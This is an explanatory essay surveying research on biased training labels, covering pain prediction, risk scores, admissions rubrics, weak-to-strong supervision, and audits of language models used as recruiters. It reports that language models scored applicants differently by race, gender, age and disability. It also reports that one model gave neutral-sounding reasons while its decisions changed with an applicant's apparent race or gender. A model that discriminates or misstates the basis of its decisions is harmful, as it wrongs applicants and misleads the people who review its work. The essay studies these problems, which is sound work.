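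More than half of the racial gap remains unexplained, and may come from outside the knee or from damage that X-rays don't show. The network also predicts any one person's pain poorly, accounting for 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the grades. Surgeons tend to operate on knees that look bad on an X-ray, so the choice of measure could affect who gets a new knee. Replacing the grades with the network's scores would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11 to 22 percent, but the researchers had no data on whether surgery would help those patients.

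The project depended on a federally funded study that had X-rayed patients and asked them about their pain. Every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays with patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find, according to slides on the research from the National Academies. The slides describe the machine-learning problem as straightforward once the researchers had those data.

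### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Nobody has a record of every crime, so developers of the risk software that courts use can't replace arrests with offenses as easily as Optum could replace costs with illnesses. They can still choose the model's features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when labels are biased, a feature that helps predict the recorded label can make predictions of the true one worse. The usual advice can therefore fail when it tells developers to include every available feature because a good learning algorithm will ignore any that don't help.

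Their main example is the neighborhood a person lives in. Suppose two people each have three past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offenses in the first person's neighborhood and for a quarter in the second's, so the first has probably committed about 6 offenses and the second about 12. Suppose also that in each neighborhood, people with a record commit 8 offenses on average over the same length of time. Each person's future offending tends to fall halfway between their own past level and that average.

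| | Heavily policed neighborhood | Lightly policed neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated past offenses | 6 | 12 |
| Expected future offenses | 7 | 10 |
| Expected future arrests | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A model given only the number of past arrests makes the same prediction for both people. If the developer adds the neighborhood, the model predicts arrests more accurately, but it now rates the first person as the greater risk, even though the second is likely to commit more offenses.

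The general result compares two models trained on the recorded label Y, one with features X alone and one with an additional feature Z. Measured by squared error on the true label Y\*, adding Z changes the error by

(reduction in error on Y) − 2 × (average covariance of the fuller model's prediction with Y\*, among people with the same X).

A positive result means the fuller model is worse. The first term is never negative, so the more Z improves predictions of the recorded label, the more it must also reveal about the true label to be worth including. If Z enters the model linearly, adding it always makes the model worse when its correlations with the recorded and true labels have opposite signs among people with the same X. In the example, living in the heavily policed neighborhood is correlated with more arrests but fewer offenses.

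Including a feature always does harm when the signs are opposite, but it can also do harm when they match. For a yes-or-no feature that shifts everyone's prediction by the same amount, the formula implies that including it helps only if the true gap between people with and without it is more than half the recorded gap and in the same direction. For example, if people from one neighborhood have a rearrest rate 20 percentage points higher than otherwise similar people from another, but their true reoffending rate is only 8 points higher, the developer should leave the neighborhood out, because 8 is less than half of 20.

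The employer in the two-worlds example could apply this to group membership. In World 1, applicants with the same grades are equally deserving whatever their group, so the true gap is zero. A model trained on grades alone invites everyone with high grades and nobody else. It makes 200 mistakes in World 1, compared with 240 for a model that includes the group. In World 2, the recorded gap is real, and leaving the group out increases the mistakes from 180 to 200. The employer can calculate the recorded gap from the data but has to get the true gap from somewhere else.

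Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced the same difficulty with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knew who had actually reoffended, the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions about its relationship with location. Among people of the same age and arrest record, the model without location did better if those from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend, and the model with location did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The simulations can't establish which assumption is right, but they show that the choice of model depends on it.

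The researchers' other test used a synthetic version of the hospital data from the spending study, and it included a measure of the true label. They compared two models that predicted future cost. One used all 150 available features, including past spending and demographics, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. The model with fewer features found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, however many places the program had, and it also enrolled more Black patients. A developer who has only cost labels can therefore reduce the damage by removing past costs from the inputs. The researchers again needed data on illness to confirm that the change had helped. They suggest collecting true labels for a small sample, which may be enough to choose the features even if it is too small to train a model.

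If the errors in the labels are purely random and unrelated to any feature, the usual advice holds and more information generally helps.

### Gender in application text

Removing a feature achieves little if the model can infer it from the others. Isley and colleagues used master's applications to test a formula for the bias a model inherits, 2b × d. Here b is the average number of points they added to men's scores and subtracted from women's, and d is how much swapping the gender in an application changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man.

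A model without access to gender predicts the true score plus the average adjustment among people with similar applications. If 90 percent of the people who write in a certain way are men, their average adjustment is 0.9b − 0.1b, or 0.8b. If an application is rewritten to resemble those from a group that is only 10 percent men, the adjustment becomes −0.8b. The difference is 1.6b, which is 2b times the 0.8 drop in the share of men.

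The researchers turned each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts into text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's content. Predictive models commonly use embeddings to process documents, but nobody chooses what each number represents. A model could predict gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6 percent. The AUC was 98.2 percent with an open-source embedding model. For domestic applicants, a model could also predict from the embeddings whether someone was white, with an AUC of 91.9 percent.

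The researchers then imagined a program that admitted the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As the men's advantage grew, the share of women in the class fell steeply. It was close to zero when b reached 2.5, which means a 5-point gap on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. The class's average true score fell too, because less qualified men took the places of more qualified women.

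### Removing gender from the text

The most obvious repair is redaction, which removes signs of gender before the model processes the text. Amazon's engineers tried a small version of this when they neutralized the word "women's". Isley and colleagues redacted much more thoroughly, using a language model to replace names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they", and to neutralize titles, family roles and memberships such as fraternities. A model could still predict gender from the redacted text with an AUC of 81.3 percent, because subtler patterns remained. A model trained on biased scores could use those patterns to give women lower scores.

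The usual audit test would not detect this. Redaction turns the male and female versions of an application into the same text, so the model must give them the same score and passes the test. But real men's and women's applications also differ in ways that redaction doesn't remove, and the model can still penalize those differences.

A more aggressive approach, orthogonalization, adjusts the embeddings until they no longer correlate with gender. Done perfectly, it would produce demographic parity, which penalizes whichever group is better qualified. The researchers also warn that it might count as illegal gender balancing. In their data, models trained on the adjusted embeddings admitted a lower-scoring class than their preferred method did and still showed moderate bias in the audit test.

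Marginalization scores both the male and female versions of each application and takes a weighted average. This also passes the audit test by design, but here it penalized women for a bias that the labels didn't contain. The admissions officers' scores showed no significant difference between equally qualified men and women. The model trained on the unaltered scores had slightly favored female versions, apparently because gender was a proxy for missing qualifications, and averaging the versions removed that advantage.

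### A rubric written with experts

Isley and colleagues propose giving the model only facts that experts consider relevant to the decision, rather than removing suspect information from the text. With the program's admissions staff, they drew up a rubric of 396 items. Of these, 335 come from transcripts (such as grades in particular subjects), 39 from letters of recommendation (such as the strength of the endorsement), 14 from essays and eight from résumés. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to read each document and fill in the items, then fitted an ordinary regression to the biased scores to determine how much weight each item should get.

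Gender was only weakly predictable from these "rubric embeddings," with an AUC of 61.7 percent. The models trained on them showed almost no bias in the audit test, however large the men's advantage was. At every level of added bias, they also produced the highest-scoring and most gender-balanced admitted classes of all the methods tried. On other measures of quality, such as previous grades and scores on the GRE, a standardized admissions test, they were competitive but not always best.

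Adding the text embeddings back to the rubric made the model better at predicting the biased scores and worse at predicting the true ones, the pattern Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe. Once the model has the rubric items, the embeddings add little information about an applicant's merit but a lot about gender. Among applicants with the same rubric items, men's true scores were about 0.17 points higher than women's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With b = 1, the recorded gap would be about 2.17 points. By the half-the-gap rule, information about gender would do more harm than good here, and for any b above roughly 0.09.

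The researchers also trained models on random subsets of the features. Bias stayed near zero even with a tenth of the features, but the quality of the class improved as they added more. A short rubric may therefore be enough to prevent gender bias, though identifying the best applicants requires a longer one.

This took considerable work from the admissions staff. The researchers began with the program's scoring guide, watched how officers reviewed applications, and revised the rubric over several rounds when a preliminary model's scores differed sharply from the officers' own. These revisions give the rubric an advantage in the main test, which treats those officers' scores as the truth. Outside an experiment, if the officers really were biased, a developer who kept adding items until the model agreed with them might also add proxies for gender.

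A further test partly answers this concern. The researchers used the first-year grades of students who enrolled in 2024, in quantitative courses only, as the true label and again added an artificial advantage for men. The students selected by the rubric models again had better grades than those selected by the embedding models, and their gender balance changed much less as the bias grew. Grades are less open to an admissions officer's prejudice, but they exist only for admitted students.

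The bias in every version of the experiment was artificial, and in the main version it depended only on the applicant's gender. Real assessors may give too much or too little weight to a legitimate qualification. If women are more likely to have worked in public service, for example, biased scores could teach the model to undervalue public service. The rubric would include that experience, and the model would mark down men and women equally for having it, so an audit test would not detect the bias.

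To see how much this matters, Isley and colleagues gave the artificial advantage to applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still passed the audit test and admitted more women than the embedding models. But the quality of the class they admitted fell as the advantage grew, and eventually dropped below that of the embedding models. The rubric listed those majors, and the researchers had set up the regression so that it could give them their full weight. A developer who knew that the advantage was undeserved could have removed the three items or limited their weight, but could not have told from the biased scores which items to distrust.

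## Whether language models can judge the labels they learn from

Isley and colleagues used a language model only to fill in a rubric, but such models have also learned from employment law, job descriptions and decades of research on discrimination. A developer can ask one whether a past decision was justified. So premise 5 of the argument, that a model has no knowledge beyond its labels to judge them by, is false of language models if taken literally. It is less clear whether they have learned the right things, and whether that knowledge affects their decisions.

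Stating a fairness norm, spotting labels that break it, and following it are different abilities. A language model, like a person, can state that a medical school shouldn't mark down applicants for foreign surnames, yet fail to recognize that a particular rejection at St George's broke this norm, and break it too when screening applicants itself.

### Reducing bias by instruction

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model becomes less biased when simply asked to. They used models from the AI company Anthropic with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Anthropic had trained the models with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training favors the kind they prefer.

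Researchers asked language models questions that gave too little information to choose a person without relying on a stereotype. In one example, a grandfather and grandson were trying to book a cab, and the model had to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer was that nobody could tell. Adding a sentence that asked for an unbiased answer reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43 percent. When the model also wrote out how to avoid stereotypes before answering, the reduction was 84 percent. The researchers never defined bias, so the model had to draw on what it had already learned. They suggest that its training text contained many examples of discrimination, and perhaps fewer of people identifying and correcting it, and that a model can learn from both.

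In a second test, closer to a real decision, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student to a popular class, given the student's race, sex, grades and entrance exam score. When only the race was changed, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white one. When it was told that race must play no part and wrote out some reasoning first, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student than the white one, so race still affected its advice.

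The result also depended on how much training with human feedback the model had received. With the instruction alone, the gap was 15 points against Black students after 50 steps of this training, zero after about 600, and 10 points in their favor after 1,000. To know to stop at 600, a developer would have to decide that the gap should be zero and measure it. In a third test, the researchers could make the largest model match its pronouns to the real share of women in each occupation, or ignore that share, by changing the instruction. They took no position on which was better.

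*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that the models it tested were not morally sensitive and did not use outside feedback effectively while correcting themselves.

### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

Ganguli and colleagues did not train their models on biased decisions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied what happens when a capable model learns from labels that are often wrong. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To simulate this, they trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels.

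The larger model, or student, usually became more accurate than its teacher. The researchers measured the improvement as

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

In one image test, the teacher was 56.6 percent accurate, a student trained on its labels reached 64.2 percent, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9 percent. The teacher's labels were therefore enough for the student to recover 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 42 percent. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80 percent when training also rewarded confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. Students recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

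Burns and colleagues think this works because the student already has most of the knowledge it needs. If a large model can already represent whether a review is positive or negative, the labels mainly have to show that the developer wants this distinction. The teacher's mistakes are harder to learn because they may not match anything the student represents. With unlimited data, though, the student would learn to copy the mistakes too and recover none of the gap. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, such as stopping training early or limiting how closely the student can fit the labels.

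Random mistakes are the easiest to outgrow. Burns and colleagues showed this with three sets of labels for the same task:

1. A simple teacher used some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its errors. The student hardly improved on it.
2. The researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were no more accurate than the first teacher's. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
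3. They added random flips to the first teacher's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the first teacher, which suggests that it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The recruiters' scores followed the same pattern, since averaging removed their individual slips but not the penalty they shared.

A penalty for belonging to a group is usually easy for a model to imitate. In another experiment, the researchers put the wrong labels on the longest texts, and student models learned those errors much faster than the errors of a weak model. A foreign surname is probably about as easy to detect as a long text. In the extreme case, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into the question, and the average gap recovered fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent. They also warn that future models may imitate people more easily than their students imitated small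 models. I think that worry already applies to hiring, because a language model has processed enough prejudiced writing to predict what a prejudiced recruiter would decide.

### Teachers whose errors follow group lines

Those experiments did not use labels biased against a group of people. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) came closer by training teachers on pictures in which some combinations of features were rare. In one set of faces, age and gender were so closely linked that only 0.5 percent of the pictures broke the pattern. A teacher can learn to rely on such a link, and its labels then mislead the student about the pictures that don't fit it.

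Students still did better than their teachers, on average, when the minority made up the same share of the newly labeled pictures as of the teacher's own training data. The advantage shrank as the two shares moved apart, even if the new pictures were better balanced. The researchers' theory explains why for a simple kind of model. If the student and teacher represent group differences in unrelated ways, the part of each one's error that comes from group imbalance is proportional to

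- teacher: (minority share in the test − minority share in the teacher's training data)²
- student: (minority share in the newly labeled data − minority share in the teacher's training data)²

Suppose the minority is 40 percent of the teacher's training data, 10 percent of the newly labeled data and 50 percent of the test data. The squared difference is (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for the teacher and (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 for the student, so this part of the error is nine times as large for the student.

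Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, without any record of group membership. When the teacher had been trained on an unbalanced set of pictures, however, those examples tended to leave out the minority. Accuracy for the worst-served group still rose in these tests, but an employer would want to check for the same gain before using the method to correct bias against a minority. A more basic difference from hiring is that these teachers made mistakes because they were trained on few correctly labelled minority examples, whereas a prejudiced panel can misjudge a group however many of its members it sees.

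Other follow-ups also limit what an employer could expect. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that students often do worse than their teachers on data that differ from their training data. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to learn when a teacher's label is reliable, but the method uses the teacher's internal activity, which nobody can read from a human panel.

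Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a result much like the two-worlds example. For students that learn by certain linear methods, they construct two worlds in which each of two teachers gives the same labels, and everything else a developer can observe without correct labels is also the same. The best student comes from giving the first teacher five-eighths of the weight in one world and three-eighths in the other. The developer needs correct labels to tell which world they are in, however much unlabeled data they have. The number of correct labels required depends on how many differences between the teachers' students remain unresolved, and there can be few of these even if the student is a large model.

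### Finding the wrong labels in a file

A developer could instead have a language model read the records and flag the labels that look wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) tested this on datasets that record whether one text is consistent with another. The models disagreed with up to 40 percent of the labels in some datasets. Experts then re-examined disagreements and found a considerable number of label errors in every dataset. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o-mini mark individual steps of written reasoning as biased or unbiased, partly by looking for stereotypes. They used the marks to train a smaller model that scores reasoning for fairness.

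In both cases the evidence is in the text, but a job applicant's file may contain neither the panel's reason for rejecting them nor the fact that would have justified the rejection. In the two-worlds example, a language model could point out that the job requires driving and that the records don't mention licenses, which would be useful to the employer. It could also report that audit studies have found discrimination against people like those in group b. But the files are identical in the two worlds, so the model would give the same answers in both.

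General knowledge about discrimination can still be useful if the model treats it as a probability. Let p be the probability that the employer is in World 1, where the panel was biased. Of the 55 high-grade applicants from group b whom the panel rejected, 30 deserved an interview in World 1 and none did in World 2. The chance that a given one of these rejections was wrong is therefore p × 30/55, which is more than half only if p is above 92 percent. Deciding whom to invite requires less certainty. A high-grade applicant from group b deserves an interview with probability 0.45 + 0.30p, which passes one half when p reaches 17 percent. For an applicant with middling grades, p has to reach 77 percent. So a model's estimate of p might be high enough to choose a better rule for the group but too low to identify which labels are wrong.

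Finding a value of p for one employer is difficult. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a large audit study in which employers were on average 2.1 percent less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, but varied greatly. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) describes discrimination by human employers as concentrated among a minority of them. Even a language model that had learned this research perfectly would have little information about the particular panel whose labels it was judging.

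Language models don't necessarily apply even their general knowledge when they learn from a table. *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained to generate artificial records often amplify the historical bias in the original records.

### Language models as recruiters

Researchers can test the third ability, acting on a norm, by giving a model the same application under different names. An, Huang, Lin and Tai describe such an experiment in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They created about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored them from 0 to 100.

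All five models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer took everyone who scored at least 80, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. A test that compared only Black and white applicants could have missed these differences, because the higher scores for Black women partly offset the lower scores for Black men.

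In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model answered yes or no to pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, with 24,024 pairs for race. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, answered yes to white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black-sounding ones. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender when tested with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

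GPT-3.5 Turbo favored women in the first experiment and men, by 1.92 points, in the second. The model had to give a score in the first and a yes or no in the second, and the researchers may have used different versions of it. Whatever the reason for the reversal, a model's bias in one test is a poor guide to its bias in another.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the change since 2023 came from post-training, the stage in which developers use selected examples and human preferences to shape a model that has already learned from general text. Wang and colleagues tested this by running 29 models on applications for 177 occupations and comparing ten models with their base versions, which had not gone through post-training. They also compared the models' choices with the results of decades of audit studies of human employers.

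| Positive responses, compared with otherwise similar applicants | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black applicants, compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled applicants, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

These models' biases differed from the human pattern. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large as in the base models, but it also more than doubled the penalty for disabled applicants. The base models had only small biases, but they also barely responded to qualifications, so the small biases may reflect nearly random choices rather than fairness.

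Bone and colleagues found a similar mixture in ten open models released in 2025 or later, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. Post-training made the models better at picking qualified applicants, but also 3.6 percent less likely to call back older ones. Eight of the ten moved in that direction. The post-trained models also agreed with each other much more, and the share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. An audit that asks several language models about a label and trusts them when they agree may therefore accept a mistake that the models share.

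### Anti-bias instructions in realistic settings

If a model's own choices are biased, an employer can instruct it to avoid bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, ranging from a reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple tests with only a résumé and a short task description, the instructions nearly eliminated bias, as earlier research had found.

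The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in their interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text left the bias about the same.

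All these models had just received a clear statement of the norm. They could presumably have repeated it, and they followed it in the simple tests, but adding a page of background about the company was enough to make them stop.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal activity than changing the instructions. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, and some combinations of those numbers track race or gender. The method works as follows:

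1. Run the model on artificial texts about people of different races or genders, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. Take the difference between the two averages. It gives a direction along which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model processes a résumé, move its internal numbers to that midpoint.

If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint, the last step replaces the numbers v with

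v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction. After the change, every applicant has the same position, b, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers did this at every layer of four open models. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using other texts, but the edit also worked when the only hint of race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

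The edit removes only two attributes, which the researchers chose in advance, and they did not test it for age or disability. It also doesn't correct the labels. If an employer trained the edited model on past verdicts that undervalued public service, the model could still learn to undervalue it, as Isley and colleagues' rubric models could.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might let them notice and correct a bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested this with a word-association task. For example, a model might have to assign either "Ben" or "Julia" to each word in a list about careers and families. A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. The table gives averages over 15 stereotypes.

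| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced bias in some models and had no effect in others. The OpenAI figures compare two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The effect was strongest for the stereotype linking race with guilt, which is widely known to be harmful, and weakest for words about skin tone. This may be because reasoning helps a model recognize familiar prejudices, in which case it would help less against biases that few people have written about.

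Other studies are less encouraging. *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared two versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with ordinary models on the benchmark that contains the grandfather question, and examined how reasoning steps can amplify bias. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) also found that bias can build up during reasoning, but switching reasoning off made the models perform worse. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) reports that asking for step-by-step reasoning is a superficial and unreliable remedy for gender bias, and that larger models sometimes made up context that wasn't in the question.

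In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, asking models for their reasoning removed the bias that Meta's company description had caused. The bias came back when the researchers added that the employer would accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. In every case, the model gave neutral-sounding reasons for both decisions and did not acknowledge race or gender. An employer who read only these explanations would have missed the bias, which the researchers found by submitting each résumé twice under different names.

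### Where the knowledge comes from

Language models learn about unfairness from what people have written about discrimination and from the answers people preferred during training with human feedback. Developers can also write the norms down. Ganguli and colleagues describe a method called Constitutional AI, in which people write a set of principles, a model checks its own answers against them, and further training discourages violations.

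Gaps in post-training data may help explain gaps in the models' behavior. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to post-train Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. Disability appeared in 4.6 percent of the examples, compared with 5.8 percent for gender and 5.1 percent for race. Examples that argued for disabled people's equal standing were 34 percent rarer than similar examples about gender and 40 percent rarer than those about race. Disabled applicants were also the group that post-training made worse off. This is a correlation in one model family, but it is what one would expect if models learn from the examples people give them which groups to protect. Bone and colleagues found that, in the Olmo models they tested, the added bias against older applicants came from the post-training stage that uses worked examples. The same stage improved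 the models' judgment of qualifications the most.

Premise 5 is therefore wrong about language models, though the knowledge that makes it wrong is mostly general. An employer can use that knowledge to identify a rule penalizing foreign surnames as unfair, or to find that a relevant fact is missing from the records, but not to establish how often a particular panel turned away people who deserved an interview.

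Whether a model that uses this knowledge corrects bias without human intervention depends on what counts as intervention. A model can apply a norm to far more applications than a person could read, without anyone reviewing each one. But people supplied the norm, and in these experiments they also decided what an unbiased result would look like. Ganguli and colleagues' largest model could favor white students, Black students or neither, depending on how long they trained it, and they could not tell from the model itself when to stop training.

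## What people and institutions still have to supply

People supplied a norm in the experiments on language models, but human involvement can take other forms. Someone has to choose the target, decide which differences between groups are unjust, collect evidence that the old records lack, and review individual decisions. Software can already do much of this work, but some of it also requires the authority to decide, and being right is not enough to confer that authority.

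At St George's, William Evans recognized the admissions program's bias years before the Commission for Racial Equality used its legal powers to act on it.

### Knowledge and authority

Choosing which label to predict is partly a factual matter. A program can compare several labels and show that one identifies sicker patients and another identifies more expensive ones. But the hospital and its funders have to decide whether a care program exists to save money or to treat the sickest. A language model could recommend a choice, perhaps a good one, but the hospital would still have to adopt it and take responsibility for it.

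People also have to decide which group differences are unjust. Jiang and Nachum's algorithm can adjust a model to meet almost any fairness criterion, but someone has to pick the criterion. Amsterdam, for example, chose to equalize the share of each group that Smart Check wrongly flagged. A language model might have set out the arguments for each measure better than the officials did. But the choice traded one group's burden against another's, and residents can hold a council accountable for that by voting it out, which they can't do with a model.

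Officials delegate such choices all the time, and they could delegate them to software too. But people would still have to decide to do so, and someone would need the power to withdraw the delegation.

Collecting evidence is easier to automate. An exploring algorithm can choose whom to interview, and GPT-5 mini filled in the rubric that admissions staff had helped write. But a company has to agree to hold the interviews and pay for the unsuccessful ones. Access to the records matters too, as the reporters who investigated Smart Check found.

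Reviewing individual decisions seems like the most natural job for a person. Guidance on hiring software usually recommends this remedy, and researchers have tested it more directly than any other.

### Do reviewers correct biased advice?

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés with help from what they believed was an AI system. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Four of the candidates were about equally good, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships in student and heritage groups signaled race, and all the names were men's.

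Half of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as usher. Participants screened one set of résumés without advice, then three more sets with it. The researchers simulated the advice and chose how biased it was, basing the moderate level on how three language models had ranked similar résumés.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more people from one group than the other. The table shows how often the advice and the participants each favored white candidates across 1,526 usable screening decisions.

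| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: participants | Poorly paid jobs: advice | Poorly paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favors white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favors the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Recommends none of the white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

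When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the advice, and they resisted extreme bias a little. The 90 percent figure implies that a white candidate's chance of selection for a well-paid job rose from about 75 to 95 percent, while that of a candidate from the other group fell from about 75 to 55 percent. It doesn't mean that 90 percent of the people chosen were white, because participants had to pick at least one candidate from each group.

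Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. The test, which many employers use in bias training, is a sorting task that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first tended to choose less stereotypically, and their preference for Black candidates for well-paid jobs was 13 percent higher. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from thinking about stereotypes just before screening.

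Distrusting the advice only partly protected participants. Those who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by 4 percent on average when extreme advice matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 percent when it contradicted those stereotypes. People may resist biases they recognize but miss unfamiliar ones, as some reasoning models seem to.

Most participants in the experiment were not experienced recruiters, and their choices had no consequences for anyone. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so the experiment didn't test whether recruiters would follow a biased system that preferred a clearly worse one. The researchers also excluded the 15 percent of decisions in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, though inattentive reviewers' decisions still count in real hiring. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced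 recruiters.

Better-trained reviewers would still face the problem in the two-worlds example. They can't tell from a rejected applicant's file whether the panel was prejudiced, but they might find out by phoning the applicant to ask about a driving license. Review can correct biased labels when the reviewer brings in new information. Even that may not be enough, since the doctors in the medical spending study knew about their patients and still corrected little of the bias.

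### Bias that no single decision shows

A reviewer who sees one application at a time, or only one employer's applications, can also miss a pattern that appears only in a larger set. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022.

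Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The label was therefore roughly "resembles our current staff", and the models did not learn from recruiters' past decisions to accept or reject applicants. Past hiring could still influence the label, because earlier managers had chosen those employees and the client picked which of them to use as examples.

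The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, a test that US regulators have long used to decide which hiring practices to examine. It flags a practice for adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test.

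The results looked different for individual positions. About 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 5.3 percent showed it against Asian applicants. The affected positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, about 40,800 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have gone forward.

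Pooling data from different jobs can hide a disparity because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a vendor screens 100 applicants from each of two groups for a warehouse job and another 100 from each for a finance job. It recommends 40 from group A and 60 from group B for the warehouse job, and the reverse for the finance job. The recommendations for each job fail the test with a ratio of 0.67, yet overall the vendor recommends half of each group. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues read the city's guidance as letting auditors merge data from different positions and employers.

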